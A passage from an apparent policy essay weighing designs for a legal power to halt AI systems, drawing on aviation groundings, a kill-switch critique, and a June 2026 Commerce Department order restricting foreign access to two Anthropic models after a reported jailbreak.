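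Certifiers can also be vulnerable to outside pressure. The obvious American candidate is CAISI, the federal AI testing centre. According to Rasser, it has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024, and the commerce secretary can dismiss its leaders at will. A secretary who wanted a certificate could therefore put considerable pressure on it. AI companies could also influence it, since they employ many of the people who understand the technology and might later hire its staff.

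Rasser proposes fixed terms for the agency's leaders, limits on moving between the agency and industry, public funding and several competing evaluators. The first three seem sensible. Having several evaluators compete is riskier, because officials could go from one evaluator to another until one gave them the certificate they wanted. Assigning evaluators at random would reduce that danger.

An emergency can also require action before its cause is proven, as aviation regulators accept. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the European regulator did so on 12 March, and the American one on 13 March, all before investigators had established the cause. American airlines could fly an aircraft again only after it had received the required fixes. Regulators therefore needed much weaker evidence to ground the aircraft than to let it fly again.

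An AI law could likewise allow a stop of a day or two before the independent body issues a certificate. That would improve C and D in the hospital case but bring back some of A's weakness. A two-day stop would be long enough to cover most exams, so the forbidden purposes and the rule on planned stops would have to apply from the first hour. The aviation comparison is also imperfect, because airlines can often use another aircraft and few governments want to ground planes to silence critics.

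Some critics object to requiring a kill switch at all. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares the switch to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device the US government introduced in 1993 with built-in access for the authorities. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip within a year. The article argues that a required kill switch would similarly give attackers a weakness to exploit, and would discourage foreign governments from relying on American AI.

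The objection is fairly weak for models that run on a developer's own servers, because the developer must already be able to turn them off. Anthropic withdrew its two models within hours, although no law had required it to install a switch. The objection is stronger for remote controls inside customers' equipment, where a stolen credential could let an attacker shut down a bank or a water company. The concern about foreign customers applies in both cases.

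Finally, legislatures can amend any trigger. Parliament could add exam fraud to design D's list of dangers in one line, and might do so after a scandal over leaked papers. That would at least require a public vote, whereas Indian officials extended "public safety" to exams without changing the law. But the amendment would be easier to adopt because the power, the agency and a tested switch would already exist, as in Volokh's cost-lowering slope.

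### The case for a statute

Officials who have no suitable statute may still act, as the order against Anthropic shows. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent the company a letter that restricted foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most capable models at the time. The government did not publish the letter, but a US official confirmed it to Bloomberg Government (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

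The department probably relied on export control law, which lets it tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. It had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented. It is unclear whether a foreigner's use of a model on an American server counts as an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, because existing law had not traditionally covered it.

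The dispute concerned a technique for getting a model past its safeguards, known as a jailbreak, which Amazon researchers had reportedly found. Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary about it. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Access returned by 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter to block the technique.

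The stated danger was serious, so this case is stronger evidence that officials stretch a law's scope than that they extend its grounds to trivial purposes. There is some reason to suspect a pretext, because the administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models and reportedly planned no similar controls on comparable models. But Anthropic did find something to fix, which is consistent with the government's account. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the two weeks of work as ensuring the model's "alignment" with US interests. That description leaves unclear what standard the model had failed.

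Design A would have allowed the June order. Design B would have allowed it only with a forecast of large losses. Designs C and D would have blocked it, since nobody had shown an attack in progress or a loss of control. If Sacks was right about the danger, blocking the order would have been a mistake. A legislature could address this by also allowing an order on a third finding, that a model's safeguards have failed in a way that gives users serious new help with an attack. Rasser would match the remedy to the danger, so that a narrow jailbreak led to a repair and monitoring, and only an acute threat led to an emergency order.

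Lieu uses the June order to argue for the AI Kill Switch Act. He writes that the government "had to improvise" with a trade law because it had no risk thresholds and no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. Rasser also thinks the informal process was more open to capture than an agency would be, since a private report from Amazon led to the order without independent validation. He calls Amazon a competitor, but Rozenshtein notes that it was also a major investor in Anthropic, so rivalry may not have been its motive.

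Two days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a statutory power. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* says he wanted mandatory tests by a qualified third party, which is close to design C. He also wanted safeguards against political favouritism. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of seeking strict rules to protect its own position. That criticism may have merit, since large developers can afford tests that would burden a smaller rival. It affects who should choose and pay for the tests, but not whether officials need a defined procedure.

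Perez offers broader evidence that authority to stop AI systems is missing. He used two language models to classify about 1,400 incidents in a public database of AI harms. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept for analysis. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, cases of harms such as fraud, deepfakes and biased scoring mostly lacked a legal basis for one, while cases involving physical harms and AI agents mostly lacked a technical means.

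These figures support an emergency power less strongly than they first appear to. Fraud and biased scoring are real harms, but ordinary regulators can deal with most cases, and an emergency law broad enough to cover them all would look like design A. A new legal power over AI agents would achieve little unless someone also built the means to stop them.

The June order shows that officials can still have power without a statute, but it is less clear that a statute would have changed the outcome. Under design A, officials could have issued the same order more easily. Under B or C, officials who were refused could still have sent the export control letter. Only D, or a law that applied its limits to every order stopping a whole system, would have prevented that.
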